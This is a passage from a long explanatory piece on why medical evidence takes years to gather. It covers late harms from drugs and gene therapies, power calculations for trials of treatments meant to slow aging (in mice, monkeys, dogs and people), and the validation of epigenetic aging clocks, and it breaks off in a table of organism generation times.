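Approving a drug sooner shifts risk to its first patients, who take it before anyone knows its late effects. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Other painkillers were available, so most patients would have lost little by waiting longer. Without treatment, however, most babies with the severe form of spinal muscular atrophy die or need permanent help with breathing before they are two, so a 15-year safety study before approval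 would have been useless to them.

Monitoring people afterward also protects them less when they cannot stop the treatment. Patients could switch to another drug after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, but Zolgensma cannot be removed from a child who has received it. *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026) describes advocates warning about the tumors on social media after hearing about them from their doctors.

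### Can anyone see a late harm coming?

Knowing how a treatment works can help researchers anticipate harm before cases accumulate. In 1999, the year rofecoxib went on sale, Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that drugs of its type suppress a substance that prevents clots but not one that promotes them. This gave researchers reason, five years before the drug was withdrawn, to expect heart attacks. The finding could not show how many there would be, or whether they would outweigh the drug's advantage of causing fewer stomach ulcers.

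The FDA now warns of cancer with Itvisma, a newer version of Zolgensma that doctors inject into the spinal fluid and that contains the same virus and DNA. Nobody has reported a tumor after Itvisma, but it went on sale only in November 2025. The agency also knows of a tumor with an insertion at GLI1 in another company's AAV program, which makes coincidence less likely. The gene therapy researcher Cathomen (2026) considered the Zolgensma cases foreseeable in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma*. It is harder to predict whether tumors will affect one child in 100 or one in 10,000, and doctors need that number to advise parents.

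Understanding a harm also doesn't guarantee that a redesign will prevent it. After the early leukemias, researchers changed many vectors, the viruses that carry the new gene, by removing the viruses' own promoters. Skysona's vector has this change but also has an internal promoter adapted from another virus, and ten boys who received the treatment developed cancer. In other cases the inserted DNA may not be the main cause. *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* describes two people who developed leukemia three and five and a half years after gene therapy for sickle cell disease. It attributes the cancers to bone marrow stress that arose because an early manufacturing method had supplied too few stem cells and the treatment had not worked well.

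Doctors can monitor each patient by tracking where the vector inserted. Each treated stem cell passes its insertion sites on to its descendants, so a laboratory can estimate from a blood sample how much of the blood comes from each treated cell. If one family of cells, called a clone, keeps growing, it may be turning cancerous. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), the label for Skysona, calls for this test at least twice in the first year and yearly after that, plus blood counts every three months, for at least 15 years. It advises doctors to consider extra tests if a clone is growing, especially if it reaches 10% and the insertion is in a known cancer gene.

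The insertion site alone predicts little about who will develop cancer. Every boy in the Skysona trials has some cells with insertions in MECOM, the gene most often involved in the cancers, and nobody knows which of those insertions are dangerous. A clone's growth is more informative, since all ten boys who developed cancer had a dominant clone at diagnosis. But in a French patient treated for the blood disorder beta-thalassemia, one clone expanded greatly and did not become cancerous in the following years. A precautionary stem cell transplant would have exposed that patient to a serious risk for no benefit.

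A yearly test may also miss a cancer that develops quickly. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* describes a child whose routine checks were normal until four and a half years after treatment. The child developed leukemia about ten weeks later. More frequent testing might catch such cases, but researchers will need many years of stored samples from patients who did and didn't develop cancer to learn how much warning it gives.

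## How long does it take to show that something slows aging?

A trial of an aging treatment faces two of the problems that lengthen other trials. Few healthy people die in any given year, and the benefit may start close to zero. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described a pattern in 1825 that helps show how serious both problems are. According to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, death rates in adults double about every eight years. As a formula:

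m(x) = a·e<sup>bx</sup>

Here m(x) is the death rate at age x, a sets the overall level, and b sets how steeply the rate rises with age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this formula to American men from 2010 to 2019, with b at about 0.085 per year. On that curve, about 1.5% of men die each year at 65, 2% at 69 and 8% at 85.

Suppose a treatment makes people biologically one year younger, so that 70-year-olds die at the rate of 69-year-olds. Death rates double about every eight years of age, so this would lower the death rate by about 8%. A trial would need about 5,600 deaths to have 90% power to detect that reduction, according to Schoenfeld's formula for event-driven trials. The number falls quickly as the treatment's effect grows.

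| Years younger from the first day | Reduction in death rate | Deaths needed | Person-years at a 2% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5,600 | 292,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 1,400 | 76,000 |
| 5 | 35% | 224 | 13,600 |
| 8 | 50% | 88 | 5,900 |

A treatment that slows aging is harder to detect than one that reverses some of it at once. If a drug slows aging by 10%, people who take it for five years end up six months younger than they would have been, and the difference averages only three months over the whole trial. The trial then needs 16 times as many deaths as in the first row, or about 90,000. If 2% of participants die each year, that means following about 900,000 people for five years. The average difference reaches a year only if the trial lasts 20 years. A statistical test that gives later deaths more weight would reduce the number of deaths needed by about a quarter.

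Enrolling older people can shorten a trial, because the death rate at 85 is about four times the rate at 69. But death rates seem to climb more slowly after 80, although bad records may explain some of that. If the slowdown is real, being a year younger at that age lowers the death rate by less than 8%. A drug that works when started at 65 may also come too late at 85.

Fewer deaths would not prove that a drug had slowed aging, either. Researchers often treat b as the rate of aging, and a drug that cut death rates by the same percentage at every age would lower a without changing b. Distinguishing a change in b from a change in a requires data from a wide range of ages, and *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* warns that this is hard because estimates of the two tend to vary together.

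### Three years in mice

Mice rarely live much beyond three years, so researchers can follow them for their whole lives. The best-known program to do this is the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), run by the US National Institute on Aging (NIA). Every year it invites proposals and picks candidates based on how strong the evidence is that they might extend life. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas then test each candidate at the same time, using the same procedures. They use genetically mixed mice so that results don't depend on the peculiarities of one inbred strain.

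The program's most important result is for rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system after organ transplants. The test began in 2006, and the result came out in 2009. The researchers had trouble making a form of the drug that stayed stable in food, so the mice were about 20 months old when they first received it, very roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. Even so, the age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. According to *Bench to bedside*, at least twelve other groups have since studied rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, making it the most reproducible drug of its kind.

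A round of testing takes about three years, but the program starts testing new candidates every year, so it doesn't have to wait three years between results. Most candidates fail. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* reports eight successes among 35 agents. Some successes are partial. The three drugs in *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* lengthened life only in male mice.

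Researchers designed the ITP's tests to detect a change of about 10% in average lifespan, which in people would be around eight years rather than one. If a drug made people eight years younger from the first day, a trial would need only 88 deaths to detect the benefit. Human trials look discouraging mainly because few people expect a first drug to have such a large effect.

### Old animals and short-lived species

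The accident with rapamycin suggested that researchers could save time by starting treatment late, since a laboratory that can obtain old mice doesn't have to wait for young ones to age. The ITP also gave rapamycin to mice from nine months of age, and *Longevity, aging and rapamycin* reports no obvious difference in the size of the effect between the early and late starts. Before these experiments, according to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*, most researchers believed that a treatment started late in life would do little.

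A trial that starts treatment late in life can miss a treatment that has to begin early. In 2019 Oliver Hahn and colleagues reported that mice gained little from a restricted diet started in old age. The opposite may be true of metformin, a common diabetes drug. The ITP found no significant effect on lifespan from metformin alone. But Nir Barzilai, a geneticist who wants to test it in people, told lifespan.io that a reanalysis of the program's data found it did better in the second half of the animals' lives. If he is right, a trial that starts with young mice could miss the benefit. However, a pattern that researchers look for after the main result has failed needs a new experiment to confirm it.

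Short-lived species save far more time. The roundworm *C. elegans* lives about three weeks, and the turquoise killifish, the shortest-lived vertebrate commonly kept in laboratories, lives four to six months. Rapamycin is the best example of this approach working. In 2003 researchers found that worms with a mutation in TOR, the gene for the protein that rapamycin blocks, lived longer. Similar results followed in yeast and flies and led to the mouse experiment.

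Resveratrol, a compound in red wine, shows how the approach can fail. In 2006 Dario Valenzano and colleagues reported that it lengthened the median life of killifish by more than half. When the ITP later gave it to mice, they lived no longer than usual.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often results carry over from one species to another. The ITP's record gives a rough idea. Reviewers chose its 35 candidates because earlier evidence looked good, and 27 of them failed, though not all of that evidence came from short-lived species. Even between mice and rats, it can be unclear whether a result carries over. *Finding Ponce de Leon's Pill* describes an experiment in which metformin did not lengthen the lives of rats, but neither did a restricted diet, which usually does, so the experiment may have been unable to detect any benefit.

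Worms and killifish are therefore good for choosing what to test next. Researchers can use them to screen more candidates early on, but they still have to do the slower experiment.

### Thirty years in monkeys

Two American studies tested calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys, which often live into their late twenties in captivity. The restricted diet had about 30% less food but enough nutrients. The National Institute on Aging (NIA) began its study in 1987 and eventually included 121 monkeys. The University of Wisconsin began its study two years later and included 76.

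The two monkey studies of calorie restriction initially had different results. The Wisconsin team found that restricted monkeys lived longer, and that control monkeys died at about 1.8 times their rate. At the NIA, the diet did not improve survival, whether monkeys started it young or old. According to *Requirements for essential micronutrients during caloric restriction and fasting*, the NIA monkeys that started young seemed to develop cancer, heart disease and other illnesses later than controls, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

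The control groups offer a likely explanation. According to *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span?*, Wisconsin let its control monkeys eat freely, while the NIA gave its controls a diet that prevented obesity. At age 17, Wisconsin males weighed about 12% more than NIA males. The Wisconsin food also contained far more sugar. Wisconsin may therefore have measured the benefit of not overeating, and the NIA the benefit of eating less than a sensible diet provides. In a joint analysis, *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017), the two teams concluded that restriction does help and that differences in design probably accounted for much of the disagreement.

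Chance may also have played a part. By Schoenfeld's formula, even after every monkey had died, the Wisconsin study would have had 90% power only if calorie restriction cut the death rate by about half. Each study would probably have missed a reduction of a quarter.

More monkeys would have reduced the role of chance, but not the effect of the choice of control diet. A mouse laboratory that picks a poor control diet can repeat the experiment in three years. The monkey researchers chose their control diets in the 1980s and learned more than 20 years later how much the choice mattered. A third study to settle the question would take about as long.

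### Pet dogs

Dogs age several times faster than people, live in the same homes and get many of the same diseases. The Dog Aging Project, a US research program, is testing rapamycin in a trial called TRIAD. The project planned to enroll 580 large dogs aged seven or older, treat them for one year and watch them for two more. Nagy (2026), in *Why canine healthspan matters more than lifespan*, cites a 2025 report that the team had screened 252 dogs and randomized 158, just over a quarter of the target. Treating and watching each dog takes a fixed three years, and slow enrollment has added to the wait.

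Loyal, a San Francisco company, is further along commercially. Its main drug, LOY-002, is a daily pill meant to improve metabolism in older dogs. The company's trial, STAY, finished enrolling 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics in July 2025. Loyal's *The first longevity drugs for your dog* explains that the company chose dogs aged ten and over because younger ones would have taken longer than the planned four years to show an effect on lifespan. If half of the dogs die during the trial, it will have 90% power to detect a reduction of about 22% in the death rate. The last dogs to join will complete four years in mid-2029.

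Loyal can start selling the drug before then if the FDA grants conditional approval, which resembles accelerated approval for human drugs. The company has to show that the drug is safe, that it can manufacture the drug properly and that there is a "reasonable expectation" the drug works. It can then sell the drug for up to five years, renewing the approval annually, while it collects the rest of the evidence.

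The FDA accepted the evidence for a reasonable expectation in February 2025 and the safety data that December. Only the manufacturing section remains. In January, Loyal (2026) expected to apply for conditional approval in 2027, but its funding announcement a month later put the last submission in 2026. dvm360's *Lifespan extension drug in development for senior dogs reaches a new milestone* (2026) also gives 2027 for the manufacturing review. As of early December 2026, no drug for extending a dog's life had received either kind of approval.

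Loyal also hopes to get conditional approval in 2027 for two drugs for larger dogs, LOY-001 and LOY-003. That looks optimistic for LOY-003, since a November press release, *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* (2026), still describes it as being in early development.

A positive result in dogs would be the first good evidence that a drug can lengthen life in a large animal outside the laboratory. But vets euthanize many pet dogs that become ill, so the date of death depends partly on the owner's decision. This should not favor the drug as long as owners don't know which pill their dog gets, but it makes lifespan a less purely biological measurement than it is in mice.

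### The metformin trial that never started

The best-known plan for a human trial counts diseases as well as deaths, to avoid the wait for deaths alone. Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) would give about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes either metformin or a placebo for six years. Its main endpoint is the time until a participant develops a new age-related condition or dies. *Recommendations for biomarker data collection in clinical trials by longevity biotechnology companies* lists the conditions as heart attack, coronary heart disease, most cancers, and dementia or the milder impairment that can precede it.

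Counting all these events together makes the trial much shorter. Suppose 6% of the placebo group has one of them each year and metformin prevents a fifth of them. A trial of 3,000 people would reach the 844 events it needs in about six years. If it counted only deaths, at 2% a year, it would take three times as long. Detecting the 8% reduction that comes from being one year younger would require 5,600 events, which is more than the number of participants, so the trial could not detect it with either endpoint.

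Barzilai and his colleagues took the idea to the FDA in 2015, and the agency was willing to accept the design. But metformin is a cheap generic drug, so no company stands to earn much from a new use for it. MedPath puts the cost of the trial at $45 million to $70 million, a small fraction of what an osteoporosis trial can cost. *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026), a news story for *Science*, reports that the trial had still not started for lack of funds. If it had begun in 2016 and run for six years, the answer would have arrived around 2022, so the delay has already lasted longer than the trial would have.

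Barzilai told lifespan.io that the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) was now handling the plan. He expected Eli Lilly to run a similar trial with one of its GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide, and thought 2,000 people might be enough. A company with a patented drug has a reason to pay for such a trial, so the trial design may be more useful than metformin.

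The case for metformin has weakened while the trial has been delayed. An early British study found that diabetics on metformin outlived people without diabetes, but a later Danish study found no such advantage. Neither study was randomized. Better evidence comes from the Diabetes Prevention Program, which from 1996 to 1999 randomly assigned people at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a placebo or a program of diet and exercise. *Lifestyle and Metformin Interventions and Risk of Multimorbidity in Adults With Prediabetes* (2026) used insurance records to see which of 1,173 participants later developed at least two chronic conditions. Compared with placebo, the hazard ratio was 0.79 for diet and exercise and 0.91 for metformin, though the metformin result could be due to chance.

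Barzilai objects to using this program's follow-up as evidence against metformin because, once the original trial ended, some people on placebo started taking the drug and some on the drug stopped. That would make any benefit look smaller. But people also took up or abandoned the lifestyle changes, and those changes still showed a benefit more than 20 years later. The follow-up was also too small to rule out a modest effect of metformin. It had about 680 cases in the two groups, enough for 90% power only if the drug reduced the rate by about 22%. A true reduction of 9%, close to what the Gompertz arithmetic gives for one year, could easily have gone undetected.

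### What researchers are testing in people now

ASPREE, a very large trial with a composite endpoint, has already finished. It tested daily low-dose aspirin in 19,114 healthy older people, most of them at least 70, and its main endpoint was survival without dementia or lasting physical disability. *Effect of aspirin on healthspan in community-dwelling older adults* reports that enrollment began in March 2010 and that participants stopped taking the pills in June 2017, when an analysis showed that continuing was very unlikely to reveal a benefit. The researchers needed just over seven years to learn that aspirin did not help. An Australian trial called STAREE uses the same endpoint to test a statin.

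In February 2026 ARPA-H awarded up to $144 million to seven teams to prepare for large trials of treatments that extend healthy life. Andrew Brack, who runs the program, told Leslie that researchers need early measures of aging to run trials "that don't last 20 years".

One of these teams, led by UT San Antonio, will run a trial called VITAL-H. It plans to enroll 726 people in their sixties and give them rapamycin, semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo. The university had not begun recruiting when it announced the five-year contract, which is worth up to $38 million. At the death rate of 65-year-old American men, only about 11 participants would die each year, too few for the trial to measure survival. It will measure intrinsic capacity, a combined score for physical and mental abilities, which the team wants the FDA to accept as an endpoint. The trial can show whether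 the drugs change the score within five years, but researchers will need data from other people, followed for longer, to learn whether a better score means a longer or healthier life.

### Does preventing several diseases count as slowing aging?

Supporters of composite endpoints argue that because people die of particular diseases, a drug that slows aging has to delay those diseases. *The goal of geroscience is life extension* traces the proposal to a 2009 article that treated aging as the sum of age-related diseases. A composite is also practical, because the FDA normally approves drugs for specific diseases and already knows how to judge such outcomes.

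A drug may do well on such an endpoint without affecting aging at all. Suppose heart disease accounts for 40% of the events in a trial. A drug that halves heart disease and does nothing else would reduce the total by 20%, the same reduction another drug could achieve by delaying every disease a little. Statins and blood pressure pills might pass this test. A combined result can also hide effects on its parts, as it did in ASPREE. The trial's main endpoint was almost identical in the two groups, but about 14% more people died on aspirin than on placebo, and cancer accounted for most of the extra deaths.

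A longer lifespan doesn't prove that a drug slows aging. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that only suppresses tumors can make them live longer. In 2013 Frauke Neff and colleagues measured more than 150 traits in mice on rapamycin. Many traits of aging did not improve, and several that did improve also changed in young mice, which suggests that the drug had not slowed aging in those respects. However, *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* cites a study in which treated mice had less age-related damage in the heart, liver, tendons and other organs. Biologists still disagree about whether rapamycin slows aging, even though it has lengthened the lives of mice more reliably than any other drug.

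The distinction may not matter much to a patient or a regulator, since a pill that prevents a fifth of heart attacks, cancers and dementia cases would be worth taking whatever its mechanism. It does matter for the claim that the drug slows aging, because that claim leads people to expect protection against diseases the trial did not count.

The most convincing sign of slower aging in a trial like TAME would be a similar delay in diseases that have little else in common. But if the trial's 844 events were split evenly among heart disease, cancer and dementia, and the drug reduced each by a fifth, the trial would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the reduction in any given disease, and about a 10% chance of detecting it in all three. Enrolling 9,000 people instead of 3,000 would raise the chance for each disease to about 90% without making the trial longer.

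## Can a blood test of biological age replace a lifespan study?

A biological-age clock is a formula that estimates aging from molecular measurements, usually of a blood sample. A trial could take blood before treatment and again a year or two later, instead of waiting for participants to fall ill or die. The better clocks predict which people of the same age are likely to die sooner. But nobody has yet shown that a treatment that lowers the reading also lengthens life.

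### How researchers build a clock

Most clocks use DNA methylation, chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA. At many sites, the share of DNA copies with a tag rises or falls with age. Statisticians measure those shares in people of known age and fit a regression:

predicted age = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

Each x is the share of copies tagged at one site, and each b is that site's weight. There are far more sites than people, so an ordinary regression would pick up chance patterns. To limit this, the fitting procedure penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock kept 353 sites. It predicts calendar age in about 50 types of tissue and cell, with a typical error of 3.6 years.

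A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless in a trial, because it would give everyone born on the same day the same reading. *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes later clocks, which therefore aim at health. PhenoAge estimates a risk score that combines age with nine blood tests and was fitted to deaths among 9,926 Americans. GrimAge estimates past smoking and the levels of several blood proteins from methylation, then combines them with age and sex to predict death. DunedinPACE estimates the speed of aging instead of age, so a reading of 1 means one year of aging per calendar year. Researchers built it by tracking 19 measures of organ function in 817 New Zealanders from age 26 to 45, then looking for methylation patterns at 45 that matched how fast each person had declined.

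These clocks measure different things. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* (Bischoff-Ferrari, Gängler and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations with calendar age of 0.92 for GrimAge, 0.60 for PhenoAge and 0.19 for DunedinPACE among 777 Swiss people aged 70 and over. A clock that correlates weakly with age can still predict death well. *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging* tested 14 candidates in a group of older Germans, and the methylation-based pace of aging predicted death best.

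Other clocks use proteins in the blood. In 2023 Hamilton Oh and colleagues estimated the ages of 11 organs, each from proteins that come mainly from that organ. People whose hearts looked unusually old for their age had a much higher risk of heart failure. Unlike a single overall age, a clock for one organ can show where a treatment acts.

### Predicting death and preventing it

A methylation clock could predict death and still fail as a test of treatments, as HDL cholesterol did, if the sites it measures are by-products of aging. Gray hair is a fair guide to age, so gray-haired people in a crowd of mixed ages are more likely to die within ten years, but dyeing their hair won't help them live longer. Similarly, a drug that erased the marks smoking leaves on DNA would lower GrimAge even if it did nothing for the lungs. Some methylation changes may even protect cells, so reversing them could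 do harm.

Disease makes a younger reading harder to interpret. Garth (2026) reports in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that six protein clocks gave younger readings in a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The drug may have slowed aging, or it may only have treated the disease that was making the patients' blood look old.

### What happened when trials measured clocks

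The CALERIE trial randomly assigned 220 healthy adults, with an average age of 38, to eat 25% less for two years or to eat as usual. The diet group ate about 12% less. Waziry and colleagues later measured methylation in 197 participants. DunedinPACE fell by 2–3% in the diet group relative to controls, but PhenoAge and GrimAge did not respond. Even for DunedinPACE, the changes in the two groups overlapped by nearly 90%.

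Waziry and colleagues suggest that a 2–3% slower pace of aging corresponds to as much as a 10–15% lower risk of death, based on studies that compared people with slower and faster readings. That probably overstates the effect of the two-year diet, because people with naturally slow readings may have been aging slowly for decades. Taken literally, a pace 2–3% slower makes a person two or three weeks younger after two years. On the Gompertz curve for American men, that lowers the death rate by less than 1%, and a 10% reduction would take about 50 years of dieting.

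An age score based on ordinary clinical tests showed a much larger effect in the same trial. It rose by 0.11 years per year in the diet group, about 85% less than the 0.71 in the control group, according to *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans*. Weight loss directly improves some of these tests, including cholesterol, so the score may have recorded the diet's effect on metabolism. The methylation data also conflicted with one another. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis* reports that the diet shifted methylation toward older age at sites known to change with calendar age.

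Two larger trials tested supplements in older people. Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues used the Swiss part of DO-HEALTH, a European trial of omega-3, vitamin D and home exercise. *Effects of daily multivitamin-multimineral and cocoa extract supplementation on epigenetic aging clocks* (2026) used part of COSMOS, an American trial. GrimAge2 is a revised version of GrimAge.

| Trial and treatment | People measured | Length | Clocks that slowed | Clocks that did not |
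|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALERIE, eating less | 197 | 2 years | DunedinPACE | PhenoAge, GrimAge, Horvath, Hannum |
| DO-HEALTH, omega-3 | 777 | 3 years | PhenoAge, GrimAge2, DunedinPACE | GrimAge, Horvath, Hannum |
| COSMOS, multivitamin | 958 | 2 years | PhenoAge, GrimAge | DunedinPACE, Horvath, Hannum |
| COSMOS, cocoa extract | 958 | 2 years | None | All five |

The effects were small. Omega-3 slowed PhenoAge and GrimAge2 by about three to four months over three years, and the multivitamin slowed two of the five clocks tested by about three to five months over two years. Vitamin D and exercise had no effect on their own. The multivitamin results, from COSMOS, are statistically fragile because the p-values were 0.017 and 0.032 with no correction for testing five clocks.

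*Effects of cocoa extract supplementation on physical performance measures* reports that in the full COSMOS trial of 21,442 people, neither supplement reduced deaths overall, but cocoa extract reduced cardiovascular deaths by 27%. So the supplement that slowed two clocks did not reduce overall deaths. Cocoa extract may have protected the heart, but it slowed no clocks and slightly sped up PhenoAge.

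This is only weak evidence against the clocks. The clock study left out anyone who developed heart disease or cancer, so it may have left out the people cocoa helped most. If the multivitamin made people five months younger, it would cut the death rate by only about 4%. A trial would need about 30,000 deaths to detect that effect, according to Schoenfeld's formula, and COSMOS had fewer participants than that.

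The evidence on drugs comes mostly from smaller studies. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies of treatments that might slow aging and calculated the same 16 clocks for each. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one. Drugs that block TNF, an inflammatory molecule, lowered nearly all the newer clocks in patients with arthritis or bowel disease. Five studies of senolytics, drugs meant to kill worn-out cells, gave conflicting results.

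The main analysis compared people before and after treatment, so it could not rule out changes that would have happened anyway. Some team members work for TruDiagnostic, which sells clock tests. Treatments also had much larger effects in sick people. By the team's rough conversion, PhenoAge fell by about 1.6 years in studies of patients and 0.2 years in studies of healthy people. The patients may have had more room to improve, but treating a disease could also lower a clock without slowing aging. For instance, GrimAge2 includes an estimate of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, so an anti-inflammatory drug is likely to lower a person's GrimAge2 score even if it doesn't slow aging.

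Metformin lowered the age estimates from three of the more reliable clocks. The evidence that it lengthens life or prevents disease in people without diabetes is still weak, so either the clocks detected a benefit early or their estimates were wrong. The TAME trial could help determine which, but it is unfunded.

### Noise, disagreement and blood cells

*When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports that retesting the same person can change an older clock's reading by 0.9 to 2.4 years. Newer versions combine many sites so that errors at single sites matter less, which reduces the typical difference to 0.3 to 0.8 years. That is still larger than most of the effects in the supplement trials. Random errors average out in a large trial, but not in a small one. *A Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention Is Associated With Improved Functional Trajectories* had before-and-after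 methylation data for only 24 frail older people. According to PhenoAge, the eight controls aged 4.1 years in six months. The difference from the treated group was statistically significant, but the Horvath and Hannum clocks barely changed.

Having many clocks to choose from makes false positives more likely. If a useless treatment were tested on 12 independent clocks, the chance of at least one significant change would be 46%. The real figure is lower because the clocks overlap, but researchers can still report only the clock that changed. Borrus and colleagues reanalyzed two studies that had reported younger readings on Horvath's clock, one of an eight-week diet and lifestyle program and the other of folic acid and vitamin B12. They calculated 11 more clocks for each study, and none confirmed the result.

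Borrus and colleagues examined people before and after major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19 to find out what a real change looks like. DunedinPACE and the newer versions of PhenoAge and GrimAge rose after all three. The original Horvath and Hannum clocks did not rise after any of them. The researchers therefore trust a result more when it appears in low-noise clocks, when it appears in clocks trained on mortality or pace of aging, and when several clocks move in the same direction.

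Agreement among clocks does not prove that they measure lasting aging. The surgery patients' readings rose within a day, and earlier work found that such increases can reverse. A day of stress seems more likely to change inflammation or the mix of cells in the blood than to age someone by years.

The mix of white blood cells in a sample matters because each type has its own methylation pattern. If one type reads 20 years younger than another and replaces it in 5% of the sample, the person appears a year younger although no cell has changed. *Epigenetic and microbiome responses to greens supplementation in obese older adults* gives a shift in cell types as a possible reason why Horvath age unexpectedly rose in a trial of a vegetable supplement. Researchers can estimate the cell mix from the methylation data and adjust for it. The CALERIE results hardly changed after this adjustment, and nearly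 all the clocks that responded in Sehgal and colleagues' collection still did. Cell mix therefore probably explains some odd results, but not most.

### What validation would take

As with bone density, the strongest evidence would come from many randomized trials that measured a treatment's effect on both the clock and health. Hardly any aging trials have both kinds of data, and no treatment has yet been shown to slow aging in people.

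Suppose funders started ten trials the size of TAME in 2027. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* gives TAME five years of follow-up instead of six, so with a year or two for enrollment, results would arrive around 2034. Ten trials run in parallel would take about as long as one, but ten might not be enough. If the drugs' true effects ranged evenly from nothing to a one-fifth reduction in events, and each trial recorded 844 events, chance would cause slightly more than half of the variation in the measured results. Even a clock that predicted the true effects perfectly would then have an R² of only about 0.47 against those results. Statisticians can correct for this noise, but doing so precisely would take many more trials.

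Regulatory review would come next. The FDA's target times for the three stages of its biomarker approval program are 3, 6 and 10 months. But AgencyIQ's *With new incubator FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* counts only 11 biomarkers that have passed, one of them a surrogate endpoint. Developers of proposed surrogates took a median of nearly four years to write the plan for the second stage, according to AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform*. Some of that work could overlap with the trials, but acceptance before the late 2030s would be fast. The trials would also validate the clock only against several years of disease and death. Validating it against the full lifespan of people who enroll at 65 would take more than 20 years.

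### Stored blood and mice

Researchers could save most of that time by measuring clocks in frozen samples from finished trials, as they did with HIV viral load. DO-HEALTH stored DNA from several points in the trial, but so far only the Swiss samples have clock results. COSMOS has blood samples from 1,829 people, taken at the start, after one year and after two. Its investigators have measured methylation in about half of these people and plan more measurements and longer follow-up.

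A trial can help test a biological-age clock only if it stored blood before and during treatment, and it is more useful if the treatment had a large effect on health. Trials of useless treatments can reveal clocks that change when they shouldn't, but cannot show that a clock changes when a treatment works. Old samples from trials of drugs that clearly reduced deaths, such as statins, would be more informative, although they would mostly test whether the clock detects protection against heart disease.

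Studies in mice are another shortcut. In 2017 Tina Wang and colleagues reported that the livers of mice on rapamycin or a restricted diet looked younger by a methylation clock. Both treatments are known to lengthen life in mice, so the result was initial evidence for the clock. But the mice had to be killed for the liver samples, so nobody could learn how long they would have lived. Blood samples would avoid this problem.

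The US Interventions Testing Program already has lifespan results for dozens of drugs, including many that failed. A laboratory could give the same drugs to new mice, take clock readings after several months and check whether the readings distinguish the drugs that extended lifespan from those that didn't. Following the mice until they died would take about three years. A clock that failed this test would be a poor candidate for use in people, but one that passed would still need human trials, because the clocks used in people measure methylation at human sites and a drug that works in mice may not work in people.

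### Where researchers and regulators stand

The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium, an international group of researchers, wants clocks to become surrogate endpoints but does not consider them ready. Moqri writes in *BIOMARKERS OF AGING* (2025) that the field still has no consensus on how to validate the clocks.

*Turning back time* (Johnson and Sinclair, 2026) lists 41 human studies of treatments and newer clocks, and argues that many kinds of treatment can lower the clocks' readings. Johnson works for Tally Health, a company that sells age tests, but the review still calls the clocks investigational. *Effects of daily multivitamin–multimineral and cocoa extract supplementation on epigenetic aging clocks*, which reports results from the COSMOS trial, argues that the multivitamin's effects on clocks were similar in size to its benefits for memory and cancer, and that this supports using clocks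 as surrogates. One treatment cannot establish that, particularly when the overall reduction in cancer was 3% and could easily be due to chance.

*Is Aging a Failure to Resolve?* argues that a clock cannot yet stand in for better health or longer life, and that trials should pair it with a measure of function or disease. At a public meeting in May 2026, the obesity researcher David Allison argued that survival remains the most credible endpoint. His laboratory has found that counting deaths over a short period in a very large group of rodents gives results close to those of full lifespan studies. In people, the same approach would need enormous trials to detect a drug's small effect.

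The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026) summarizes that meeting, where Steven Kozlowski, the FDA's chief scientist, said that no aging biomarker was a validated surrogate or even one "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. A clock therefore cannot support full or accelerated approval. FDA officials preferred measures such as walking speed, strength and memory, because patients value improvements in them directly, so there is less need to prove that they predict something else. In early results from a survey of people involved in XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition for treatments that improve how people age, many opposed using a methylation clock as the single biomarker.

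Companies can still use clocks in early trials to choose a dose or decide which drugs to study further. At least ten XPRIZE teams were expected to start one-year trials in 2026, and the competition is building a shared store of samples from the trials. If someone keeps following the participants after the prize is awarded, those samples could help test the clocks.

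## How fast can organisms be grown and bred?

A biologist who needs results from one generation before planning the next cannot work faster than the organism reproduces. The table gives typical generation times in good conditions and the number of generations that would fit into ten years with no delays between them.

| Organism | One division or generation | Number in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 9.4 minutes | 560,000 |
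| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 263,000 |
| Human cells in a dish | 1 day | 3,650 |
| Roundworm | 3–4 days | about 1,000 |
| Fruit fly | 10 days | 365 |
| Mouse | 10 weeks | 52 |
| Wheat, speed breeding | 2 months | 60 |
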